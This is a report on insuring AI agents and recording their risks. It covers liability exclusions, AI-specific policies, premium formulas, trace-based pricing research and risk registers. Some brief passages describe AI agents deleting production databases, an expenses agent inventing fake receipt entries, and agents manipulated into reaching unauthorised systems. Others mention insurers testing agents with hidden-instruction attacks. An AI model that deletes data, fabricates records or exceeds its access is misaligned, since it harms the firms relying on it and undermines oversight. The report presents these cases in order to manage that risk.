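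If one faulty update deletes twenty databases overnight, almost everyone would say the losses have one cause. The cause is easier to dispute if an agent misreads "archive" as "delete" at one client in March, another in May and a third in August. The insurer could attribute all three losses to a single flaw in the model, while the firm could attribute them to three instructions from three people. Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying factor in the policy, for example by stating whether similar errors traceable to one bad dataset count as a single loss. For agents, the parties could name a shared software update or model version. However, a model version may be in use for a year, so naming it could put a year of unrelated mistakes under one limit.

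### When a shared model fails

Insurance depends on losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $500,000 to an agent's mistake. It expects to pay $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay over $10 million less often than once in 500 years. If all the losses would come from the same fault in a model that all 1,000 firms use, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other.

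Three companies provide over 80% of the AI models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, so the second pattern is a real concern. Salangsang cites an Aon executive's view that insurers can absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit thousands of customers at once, but Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane comes from outside and has a measurable strength, whereas a model's fault has no obvious scale of severity. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions they examined covers the accumulated losses of many insured firms.

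Trout and colleagues therefore think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses from failures of the upstream model, such as outages, systemic defects and hallucinations (false output). They concede that this exclusion is easy to draft but hard to apply. In the wholesaler's case, the model may have misread a clear instruction, the service firm's software may have given it the wrong database name, or a manager may have asked for something ambiguous. Only the first is a failure of the model. To determine which happened, the insurer needs the exact model version and settings used, everything the agent read and the commands it sent. Rerunning the task may not reproduce the mistake.

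US courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs would at first favour the policyholder. Insurers therefore have good reason to demand logs. But an insurer can't prove that a fault was systemic from one firm's log, even a complete one. It needs logs from other firms or an admission from the model provider.

The exclusion could also remove far more coverage than the insurer needs to remove. Almost any mistake by an agent involves wrong output from its model, so an insurer could exclude the deletion of a single database as a hallucination, even though no other customer was affected. Leung and colleagues expect limits on the total an insurer pays for one provider's failure. Such a limit would protect the insurer while leaving isolated mistakes covered, but in a widespread failure the payout to each firm would depend on how many others had claimed.

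### What courts have decided

No court had issued a leading ruling on the AI exclusions when Insurance Journal reported on them in July 2026. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects the first disputes to concern errors policies and directors' and officers' policies, where the exclusions are broadest.

The closest decision, *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram* (February 2026), is about social media. Meta wanted its general liability insurers to defend it against thousands of lawsuits alleging that its platforms harmed children by maximising engagement. The Delaware Superior Court ruled that the insurers had no duty to do so because none of the allegations described an accident, as Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* explains. No AI exclusion affected the result. Barnes & Thornburg cautions that the ruling can be appealed and is only one court's view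 of California law.

SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists whether damage caused by AI is an accident among its open questions. An insurer could use the Meta ruling to argue that a firm which deliberately lets an agent act without approval can't call the outcome accidental. The comparison is weak if the agent broke its instructions, because the lawsuits against Meta concerned how it designed its products, while nobody at the landlord or the service firm wanted the heating off in a frost. The comparison would be stronger if the agent had switched off the boilers once before and the firm had left it running unchanged.

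## Insurance written for AI agents and the controls it demands

A firm that wants to avoid a court dispute over whether an older policy covers its agent can buy affirmative cover, which is insurance that specifies which AI-caused losses the insurer pays. Fenwick notes that insurers still exclude AI more often than they offer such cover.

An insurer can add an AI clause to a cyber or errors and omissions policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, or sell a stand-alone policy. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues found stand-alone policies with limits of up to $50 million. They describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and expect the largest deployments to need ten to a hundred times as much cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells a safety standard for agents and insurance tied to it, so he has a commercial interest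 in this market growing.

### What the policies pay for

Adding a clause on AI to a policy can reduce a firm's cover. A firm whose errors policy doesn't mention AI can argue that AI mistakes are covered up to the full limit. If the insurer adds a clause confirming that cover with a sublimit of 10%, the firm's claim becomes clear but is capped at a tenth of the full limit. AgentInsured, an anonymous website, reports that Beazley and QBE are developing sublimits of about that size. It also lists Coalition, Vouch, Embroker and Counterpart among the companies that now cover AI errors explicitly. Another anonymous site, InsureYourAgent, reports that HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium businesses in March 2026. Such reports are worth checking against the policy wording before buying.

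Armilla issues a stand-alone policy on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla (2026) announced in January that it had raised the limit to $25 million per organisation. According to its description, the policy pays for claims arising from an agent's incorrect decisions and failures to escalate, and for damage to other people's property caused by an underperforming AI system. That would help the landlord whose general liability policy excludes generative AI, and the service firm, which owes the wholesaler $360,000. But it is liability insurance, so the wholesaler couldn't use it to recover the cost of its own lost data.

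Armilla also limits cover to $5 million per model. If one faulty update deleted the databases of all 200 of the service firm's clients, the $5 million would provide $25,000 towards each $360,000 claim.

Armilla suggests questions that any buyer could put to its broker in writing. One is whether the policy defines how to decide that AI caused a loss, or leaves that decision to the insurer after a claim. Another is whether an errors policy excludes the indemnities the firm has promised its customers, as the service firm's policy may.

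### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs sells AI voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. In February, the company announced that it was the first with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026). Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the company said businesses could now insure them "just like any other employee."

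The announcement doesn't include the insurer's name, the policy limit or the policy wording. It is also unclear who can claim. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, a trade press report, describes the policy as covering agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. But ElevenLabs tells customers that agents built on its platform are only "up to 75%" of the way to certification, so a customer's agent may not be covered until the customer completes the rest. ElevenLabs counts more than three million agents on its platform, and if they all shared one $50 million limit, a fault that affected every agent would leave about $17 for each.

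A customer that wants to rely on this insurance therefore needs the policy itself. It also needs to know what happens if the certificate lapses, because the certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests every quarter, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*.

### Sellers that monitor the agents they insure

Several new companies combine insurance with software that monitors or scores the agent. One of them, Harbor, announced $10 million in funding in October 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor inventories a client's agents, checks each decision against the client's rules, and blocks decisions that break them. It reassesses an agent's risk whenever the model, tools or data change, and insures the remaining risk.

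If Harbor bears the losses, it has a reason to make its blocks work. But a client whose agent gets past a block would claim from the company that built the block and holds the records of what went wrong. A bug in the blocking software could also expose all of Harbor's clients at once. An independent copy of the logs would help with the first problem but not the second.

Klaimee, founded in 2026, scores and certifies agents before insuring them. According to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*, another firm, Algorithmic Insurance Services, arranges for insurers to fund the claims. Klaimee promises evaluation, certification and insurance "in under 24 hours", and tells buyers that neither cyber nor errors insurance will cover agents. That statement is too broad, because an errors policy without an AI exclusion could well pay the wholesaler's claim. The startup investor Y Combinator lists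 a similar company, Mount, founded in 2026 with a team of two.

A young company may sell a good policy, but it could not keep paying $5 million claims from its own funds. The buyer should check which insurer is legally bound to pay and whether it is financially sound.

### Questions and tests before cover

An insurer that can't tell careful applicants from careless ones will attract mostly firms that know the premium is low for their risk. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask whether the agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, whether it deals with customers, and how much people oversee it. They would also ask who manages AI risk at the firm, what authority that person has, and whether that person can explain a safeguard such as the rule of two.

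The insurer would then ask to see access settings, proof that staff can roll back a change, records of incidents and near misses, and figures on how often staff overrule the agent. The overrule figures can reveal a weak control. If staff at the online retailer approved all of the 3,650 large refunds that its agent proposed in a year, they may not have been reading the proposals.

Firms often answer questionnaires incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, so Trout and colleagues recommend testing the agent as well. An insurer could send the retailer's refund agent several thousand ordinary requests and count the wrong payments. It could also hire people to attack the agent with hidden instructions, to learn how bad a loss might get. Finally, it could introduce a fault, such as an order database that returns the wrong customer's records, and see whether the agent stops or pays anyway.

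Limebear estimates that AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks, compared with the 24 hours Klaimee promises. In a day, an insurer can run automated attacks on an agent, but it can't observe whether the firm's staff respond to alarms at weekends. If buyers prefer the quicker seller, other sellers may feel pressure to ask less of them.

### From the answers to a premium

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the price:

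> premium = severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose the service firm's agent performs 100,000 tasks a year. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Term | What it measures | Example | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a claim | $100,000 | |
| Probability | Chance that a task leads to a claim | 1 in 500,000 | |
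| Exposure | Tasks per year | 100,000 | $20,000 |
| System specification | Adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | 0.8 | $16,000 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the line of business | 1.25 | $20,000 |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for losses that hit many policyholders at once | 1.35 | $27,000 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | 10% | $30,000 |

To estimate how large claims will be, an insurer can use data from claims that didn't involve AI, since a mistaken payment costs about the same whether a clerk or an agent makes it. But an agent is more likely than a clerk to repeat the mistake a thousand times in a morning, so the average claim depends partly on how fast the firm can detect a fault and stop the agent.

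Probability is harder to estimate because insurers have few past claims to count, so Trout and colleagues would estimate it from tests. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests. Even if they had passed them all, and the tests had resembled ordinary work, the results would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,950, at 95% confidence. At a rate just below that, an agent doing 100,000 tasks a year would still fail about 50 times. The actual tests were adversarial, so they are a better measure of how well an agent resists attack than of how often it errs in ordinary work.

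The exposure term ties the premium to use, so if the firm doubles the agent's workload, its premium doubles, even if its revenue and headcount stay the same. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could supply the usage figures, much as a device in a lorry reports its mileage to an insurer.

The system specification term gives the firm a discount for good controls, and the value of 0.8 here means a 20% reduction. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. If the insurer measured the probability with the approval gate switched on, the result already includes the gate's benefit, and a further discount for the gate would count it twice and make the premium too low.

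The price is higher in sectors where errors cost more, such as financial services. The accumulation loading is the most uncertain term, because no insurer has seen a widely used model fail at thousands of policyholders at once. The formula leaves out the insurer's own costs, such as brokers' commission and claims handling. If those took another 20% of the premium, the price in the example would be about $38,600.

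### When a declared control is missing

A control can enter a policy either as the firm's statement, when it applies, that it has the control or as its promise to keep the control while the policy runs. According to Trout and colleagues, an insurer can also dispute a claim because a certificate has lapsed or was misrepresented.

Cyber insurers already seek to cancel policies when clients misstate their security controls. In 2022, Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, for access to its systems. Travelers found that only the firewall had this protection, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

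Suppose the service firm's application form includes the question, "Do you have a procedure for stopping the agent within ten minutes, and have you tested it in the past six months?" The operations manager ticks "yes" because the engineers once mentioned a stop button, but nobody has written a procedure or tested the button. The insurer applies the 0.8 factor and charges $30,000. If the manager had truthfully answered "no", the insurer would have applied a factor of 1.0 and charged $37,500.

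Seven months later, the agent begins deleting the wholesaler's records one at a time. An engineer presses the button. This ends the agent's program but not the jobs already in the queue, so the deletions continue for three hours. The service firm owes $360,000 and files a claim. The insurer asks for the record of the last test, but no record exists.

Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, the outcome depends on how the false statement came about and what the insurer would have done with a true one. Leaving the deductible aside, the possibilities are:

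| What the insurer can show | What it pays |
|---|---|
| The firm made the statement deliberately or recklessly | Nothing, and it may keep the premium |
| The firm was careless, and the insurer would have refused cover | Nothing, but it returns the premium |
| The firm was careless, and the insurer would have set a $100,000 sublimit for agents' mistakes | $100,000 |
| The firm was careless, and the insurer would have charged $37,500 | $288,000, because the firm paid 80% of the proper premium |

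The manager ticked a box about a test without asking whether anyone had done one. A payment of $288,000 may depend on whether that was reckless, as the insurer will argue, or careless, as the firm will.

US law can be harsher. In many states an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively over a false statement that mattered to its decision to insure, even if the firm believed the statement was true. The service firm would then lose cover for every other claim under that policy, and the wholesaler could collect only from the firm's own funds.

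If the firm had instead promised in the policy to keep a tested procedure, the cause of the loss could matter more. Under the UK Act, an insurer generally can't use a broken promise of this kind to avoid paying if keeping the promise could not have made the loss less likely, though a business policy can provide otherwise. A tested procedure could have stopped the three hours of deletions but not a single command that deleted the whole database, so the insurer would probably have to pay in the second case. This protection doesn't cover false statements in the firm's application.

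A simple remedy is for the person who runs each control to answer the insurer's question about it and attach the latest test record. ISACA's poll suggests that many firms would have to answer "no". A client should also ask to see its supplier's answers, not only the insurance certificate, because the client may know that some answers are wrong.

### Pricing from an agent's recorded actions

The formula treats all 100,000 tasks alike, though reading a file can't do the same harm as changing a live database. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from the agent's trace, the record of the actions it took.

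The method classifies each action and scores it on five factors: whether anyone can reverse it, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it comes, and how clearly the logs could tie a loss to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The method combines the average score with the worst ones to estimate the chance of a loss, then accounts for the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

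In the study's worked example, a coding agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then runs a migration, a bulk conversion of the records, on a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. The edit to the program scores 0.081 and the migration 0.621, because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. The method puts the chance of a loss at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium also includes a charge for bad outcomes, based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, about $18,327:

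> premium = 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

Hardly anyone would pay $12,324 to insure $29,200 for one job. The method is more useful for deciding when to stop the agent. In this example, it would trigger a control just before the migration. The study estimates that a human review costs a typical software company about $80.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real recordings of coding agents. In the simulation, an insurer that charged every user of a product the same price was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task. Basing prices on traces reduced the error to $569. The single price also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. As those customers left, the insurer had to raise the price because the remaining customers were riskier.

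Reviews reduced the losses themselves, while accurate prices did not. On the real recordings, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%, to about $3,100, when the method sent a task for review only if the expected saving exceeded the cost. The method reviewed 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule, which intervened on every deletion, database command and financial action, covered 25.7% of tasks but only brought the average loss in the worst 5% of cases down to about $5,000.

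Some of the accuracy in these results was built in, because the simulator generated each agent's actions from a hidden probability of failure, and the method then used those actions to estimate the loss that followed from the same probability. On 5,000 real recordings, the risk score was a modest guide to failure, rating a failed task riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

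Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims to work from, so they assigned hypothetical losses to the real recordings by rule. Expert reviewers left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues present their results as a way to compare policies, not as final insurance rates. They also limit the method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, because an agent that might do anything has no comparable history.

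In the simulation, premiums covered insurers' claims and administrative costs only 23.8% of the time when the charge for bad outcomes was 0.3, as in the example. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

### Whether insurance makes deployers safer

Insurance can make a firm less careful, since the insurer pays for most of the damage. Without insurance, the service firm gained from buying the $5,000 approval gate, which saved it an average of $7,200 per client per year. Once the firm has an errors policy with a $50,000 deductible, the gate removes only a 2% chance of paying that deductible. This saves an average of $1,000 a year, so the firm no longer has a financial reason to buy the gate.

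The insurer now has that reason instead, because the gate saves it $6,200 a year in expected claims. It can offer the firm a $5,000 discount, which leaves both better off, or refuse to insure the firm without the gate. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often enforce "certain steps". But either approach works only if the insurer can tell whether the gate is installed and switched on, because an insurer that relies on a ticked box will give the discount to firms that have no gate.

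Trout and colleagues think three decades of cyber insurance have answered whether insurers manage this in practice. They compare insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. As ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst 25% of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They attribute the wider gap partly to stricter selection of customers, required safeguards and advice on preventing losses.

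Loss ratios are weak evidence that anyone became safer. An insurer with $50 million in claims and $100 million in premiums has a ratio of 50%. If it raises its prices by a quarter and keeps its customers, the ratio falls to 40% even though the same attacks succeed. Turning away careless firms also improves the ratio without making those firms any safer. Luck alone would also produce some gap between insurers, because the comparison sorts them by each year's results.

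A survey of German businesses is more relevant. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured firms and about 250% across the economy. Insurers' demands could explain the difference, but so could careful firms being more likely to buy insurance or qualify for it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers have improved security.

One cause of that scepticism applies less to agents. Insurance can encourage ransomware attacks, because an insured firm may be more willing to pay. Nobody gains when an agent deletes a database by mistake. The problem does return with prompt injection, because an attacker may prefer a target whose insurer will cover the loss.

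Competition weakens insurers' demands, because when insurers are short of customers, a firm that dislikes the safeguards one insurer requires can go to another. Trout and colleagues think that if cyber insurers had insisted on multi-factor authentication earlier, they could have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. They want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to press for common minimum requirements for AI agents. This would limit how far insurers could relax their demands to win customers, although AIUC would also benefit if insurers chose its standard as the minimum.

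The evidence that insurers can improve safety is stronger in anaesthesia than in cyber insurance. From the 1980s, US anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers pooled records of closed claims, studied what went wrong and published safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training must account for some of the improvement, but the insurers had information that no single hospital had.

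Insurers of agents have few claims to pool, and those they have go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. The lessons of a claim may take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. Firms may also hide what they find after an incident, for fear that a victim's lawyers will use it against them.

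This limits what an insurer can learn about how often agents fail, but the insurer can still ask for basic controls. A restriction that stops an agent from deleting backups still holds after a model update, and an insurer can check it without any claims history. The same is true of a tested procedure for halting the agent, provided the firm repeats the test when the agent gets faster. For now, insurance is most likely to make a deployer safer when the insurer checks controls like these and makes cover depend on them.

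## Risk registers and who owns the risk inside the firm

Nobody had written down whether the service firm had a tested halt procedure, so its manager told the insurer that it did. Firms usually record this information in a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, its rating, the controls on it and the risk that remains after those controls.

### How an entry works

An entry describes a risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. For example, the wholesaler could write that its agent can change records in bulk, so it may wipe the live order database, which would leave the wholesaler unable to ship orders. An entry that says only "AI agents" is too vague to be useful. Separating the three parts also helps in choosing controls. Narrower permissions address the cause, an approval gate can block the event, and a backup makes the consequence less severe.

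The firm then rates the risk twice, once as it would be without controls (the inherent risk) and once as it is with them (the residual risk). The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June draft of guidance from the body that coordinates national financial regulators, advises firms to assess both for every use of AI. A large gap between the two ratings means the firm depends heavily on its controls, so it should test those controls first.

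Many firms score likelihood and harm from one to five and multiply the scores. A trivial fault that happens every week then scores 5 × 1, the same as a rare disaster at 1 × 5. Estimates in money avoid this problem, and a firm can compare them with a liability cap or a policy limit.

Finally, the firm decides how to handle the risk. It can avoid the risk by keeping the agent away from the live database, reduce it with controls, transfer it by getting a supplier or insurer to pay, or accept it. Most firms combine these. The wholesaler might reduce the risk with a backup, transfer part of the remaining loss and accept the rest.

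### The owner, the halt operator and the payer

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk owner as the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. At the wholesaler, this might be the operations director, who chose to use the agent and can withdraw it. A control owner has the narrower job of keeping one control working. For example, the database manager keeps the backup working.

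The person who halts the agent may be someone else again, such as the night-shift support lead, who doesn't decide whether the wholesaler should be using the agent. The payer is whoever covers the loss. The service firm may owe compensation, but the wholesaler owns the risk because it is the company that can't ship its orders.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who is accountable for the results and has the authority to make changes. A chief risk officer listed as the owner of sixty agents probably wouldn't be able to change their settings. COSO is sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. According to a summary by the accounting firm RSM Canada, the guidance makes business and technology managers the owners of each use of AI from end to end, while risk managers keep the inventory and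 advise.

ISACA asked the professionals in its 2026 poll who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error at their organisation. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know.

The spread of answers doesn't by itself show confusion, since respondents work for different organisations. "Responsible" could also mean owning the risk, taking the blame or paying. The 20% are more worrying, because the poll went to people in audit, governance and security, who ought to know. "The board" may be correct in that it is ultimately accountable, but that answer is not much use in a register because a board can't review every new permission for one agent.

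A risk register should never list an agent as an owner. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, published in October, dropped a draft recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". A firm that thinks of its refund agent as a member of staff might list it as the owner of the fraud check, but a person has to answer for whether the check works, even if the agent carries it out.

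### A full entry for the wholesaler's agent

The wholesaler's agent can write to the live order database. The contract uses the compromise terms, which cap the service firm's liability for data loss at $360,000 and exclude lost profit. The probabilities and dates here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent can change records in bulk, so it may overwrite or delete the live order database and leave us unable to ship orders |
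| Risk owner | Operations director |
| Before controls | 2% chance per year of losing $600,000 |
| Control 1 | A person approves any command that changes more than 100 records. Owner: service firm's head of engineering |
| Control 2 | Nightly copy that the agent can't reach. Owner: our database manager |
| After controls | 0.5% chance per year of losing $420,000 |
| Trigger for stopping the agent | More than 200 records changed in ten minutes, or any attempt to use another credential |
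| Who stops it | Support lead on shift, who revokes the credential and then calls the service firm |
| Maximum halt time | 10 minutes from the alarm to the last change |
| Last halt test | 14 September 2026; took 7 minutes |
| Contract | Service firm pays for actions outside the schedule, up to $360,000, but not for lost profit. It would owe $190,000 |
| Supplier's ability to pay | Its errors policy excludes AI. It could pay about $50,000 from its own funds |
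| Our insurance | Cyber policy covers security events only. Count $0 unless the insurer confirms cover in writing |
| Residual loss | $370,000 per event; $1,850 per year on average |
| Most we are willing to lose in one event | $150,000 |
| Decision | Buy system failure cover by 31 January 2027. Until then, the managing director accepts the excess |
| Next review | 14 December 2026, or sooner if the model, tools or permissions change |

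The residual loss comes from a subtraction:

> residual loss = loss after controls − what the supplier can actually pay − what the firm's own insurer will pay

For the wholesaler, that is $420,000 − $50,000 − $0 = $370,000. The $420,000 is the original $600,000 minus the $180,000 that the nightly copy saves in rebuilding the data.

The halt procedure doesn't reduce the $420,000, because that figure is based on a single bulk command. The procedure limits the damage from a slower fault, in which the agent corrupts a few records at a time and never reaches the approval threshold.

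The wholesaler would have to find $370,000 in the year the event happened, so the risk matters even though it averages only $1,850 a year. The $370,000 figure is also more reliable, because it comes from the contract, the policies and an estimate of costs, while the yearly average also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

System failure cover would bring the loss within the $150,000 limit. The wholesaler's own costs and lost profit make up $320,000 of the $420,000 loss. After a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $295,000, leaving the wholesaler with $125,000. This assumes no payment from the service firm, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue the supplier for the same money. The cover reduces the average yearly loss from this risk by only $1,225, so it may well cost more than it saves on average, but it would protect the wholesaler from a loss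 it might not survive.

### Marking a risk as transferred

A hurried manager might have written "transferred to supplier" in the decision field and a residual loss of zero. The contract does make the service firm pay for the deletion, but the amount shrinks as the manager checks the details:

| What the manager checks | Amount transferred | Amount the wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the supplier is liable | $420,000 | $0 |
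| Which losses the contract covers | $190,000 | $230,000 |
| Also the supplier's insurance and funds | $50,000 | $370,000 |

The wholesaler bears about 88% of the loss. The $360,000 liability cap doesn't affect this share, because the losses the contract covers are well below it. Under the more common cap of one year's fees, the service firm would owe at most $120,000, even if it could afford to pay more and the contract covered every kind of loss. The wholesaler would still bear $300,000.

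The mistake also affects the controls, because once an entry shows a residual loss of zero, the wholesaler has no apparent reason to pay for a nightly copy or test the halt. A safer practice is to enter the amount that another company will pay, name that company and attach the clause or policy wording, so that the register still shows the remaining loss.

### One control in two registers

The service firm keeps a register too, and its entry for the same deletion starts from the $190,000 it would owe. Both registers may list the right controls and still leave nobody operating them:

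| Control | Owner in the wholesaler's register | Owner in the service firm's register |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly copy that the agent can't reach | Service firm, as part of the managed service | Wholesaler, because the database is its own |
| Alarm for abnormal changes | Service firm, because it runs the agent | Wholesaler, because it knows which orders are genuine |
| Removal of unused credentials | Service firm, because it uses them | Wholesaler, because it issued them |

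Each assignment is reasonable, and an auditor who reads only one register will find it complete. But when somebody tries to restore the data, there is no nightly copy. The loss is then $600,000 instead of $420,000, and the companies can argue over which of them should have prevented the extra $180,000.

COSO recommends a responsibility matrix for important parts of an AI system, such as its prompts and the data it retrieves. These matrices usually show who does the work, who is accountable, who gives advice and who needs to know. The wholesaler and the service firm could attach a joint matrix to their contract that names exactly one accountable person for each control. Neither company would then list the other as a control owner without its written acceptance.

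Acceptance doesn't prove that the control works. The wholesaler can ask for the date and result of the last test, and the two companies can restore the database together once a year, which would quickly show whether the backup listed in both registers exists.

### Keeping the inventory complete

A firm can't assess the risk from an agent it doesn't know about, so the risk register depends on an inventory of agents. The wholesaler's agent creates several risks, and one risk, such as leaking customers' addresses, may come from a dozen agents, so the entries in the two lists don't match one to one.

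The Financial Stability Board describes how banks keep inventories of their AI systems. Some large international banks keep a central inventory in dedicated software, which records each system's purpose, risk rating, dependencies, responsible staff and approvals. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets. For agents, banks have added entries for an identifier, the tools the agent can reach, its components and its guardrails. Some banks that reuse one agent for several jobs review it once, "certify" it for use within set boundaries and record those boundaries in the inventory.

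The draft's wider list of documentation includes accountability, test findings and outside suppliers, but it doesn't mention halt times, liability caps or insurance. A bank has to add those last three to calculate its residual loss in money.

The draft also distinguishes an AI system's importance from its risk. An agent with a minor job may still have access to sensitive data or critical systems, so a firm that inventories only its important agents will miss some risky ones. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task on a test system when it deleted the production database.

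Kroll, a risk consultancy, calls forgotten agents "ghost agents" if they still have valid credentials but no owner. A firm can look for them by comparing the inventory with its hosts' lists of active credentials. It should assign an owner to any credential without a known user or have it revoked. The comparison won't find an agent that works through an employee's own login, so the firm also has to ask staff what they have built. EY similarly advises chief risk officers to make sure that registers cover informal uses of AI.

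A firm with a complete inventory can still end up with a poor register if it copies its list of causes from ordinary software. BCG, a consultancy, describes an expenses agent that couldn't read some receipts and invented plausible entries, including fake restaurant names. A register that lists only outages, bugs and hackers has no obvious place for this kind of error. BCG therefore recommends a separate risk classification for agents, covering technical, operational and user risks.

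### Entries that go out of date

An agent's permissions can grow between reviews. The online retailer's refund agent may pay out up to £5,000 a day, so a fault that goes unnoticed for three days can cost £15,000. If a manager raises the limit to £50,000 for the Christmas sales and nobody lowers it afterwards, the same fault can cost £150,000. The risk register entry would then understate the possible loss tenfold, even though the agent and its model haven't changed.

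AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its comments on the Financial Stability Board's draft, lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including new tools, credentials, approval thresholds and transaction limits as well as a new model. AIUC would usually reassess only what the change affects, which makes frequent reviews more practical. AIUC would gain commercially from more assessments, but the retailer's example suggests that an annual review is too slow. The simplest arrangement is for whoever approves a wider permission to update the register entry at the same time.

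AIUC also suggests measures of exposure that a firm can track without estimating probabilities. These include the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the number of records it can reach, and the time needed to detect, contain and reverse its errors. A sudden rise in any of these is a reason to reopen the register entry.

A change made by a supplier's subcontractor can also make an entry wrong. The wholesaler deals only with the service firm, but the service firm rents a model from another company and may run the agent on software from a third. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice. The wholesaler should record the model, its version and the date the service firm last confirmed them. If the service firm won't say which model it uses, "unknown" is a useful entry, because it shows that the wholesaler can't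 tell when to repeat its tests.

Suppose the wholesaler has four agents that rely on the same model, each with a residual loss of $100,000. Each is within the limit of $150,000, so the register shows four acceptable risks, but a faulty model update that affects all four could cost $400,000. Kroll points out that errors can also spread when one agent's wrong output becomes the next agent's input.

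The register therefore needs an entry for the shared model. The entry's owner should be someone with authority over all four agents, such as the chief technology officer, who can pay for a fallback or move two of the agents to a different model. The managers who own the individual agents have little reason to do either alone.

### What standard-setters and bank supervisors ask for

Much of the older guidance on risk registers also applies to AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a template for cyber risk registers with columns for likelihood, impact, response and owner. NIST's voluntary 2023 AI framework adds an inventory of AI systems and clear responsibility for deactivating those that misbehave. ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO standard for managing AI, requires designated managers to approve the risks that remain after treatment. Neither the NIST framework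 nor the ISO standard specifies how quickly a firm must be able to stop an agent.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the main US banking guidance on model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Three agencies issued it together in April. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for these systems under their own risk management. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG reported that the agencies planned to ask for information on AI models, including agents.

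Some of the guidance would suit agents anyway. It recommends assessing models both individually and together, because shared data, assumptions or methods can make several fail at once. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. An expert from outside the operations department might have questioned the word "transferred" in the wholesaler's entry.

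The Financial Stability Board's draft builds on the common "three lines of defence" model. The business unit assesses and controls its own risks, a separate risk function challenges the assessment, and internal audit checks both. The Express Tribune reports that the final guidance adds that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval. All twelve recommended practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

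DIGIT also describes a case in the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A result like this belongs in the register as evidence for the inherent rating. If the insurer then adds a control, it can repeat the test to support the residual rating.

### What is known of practice

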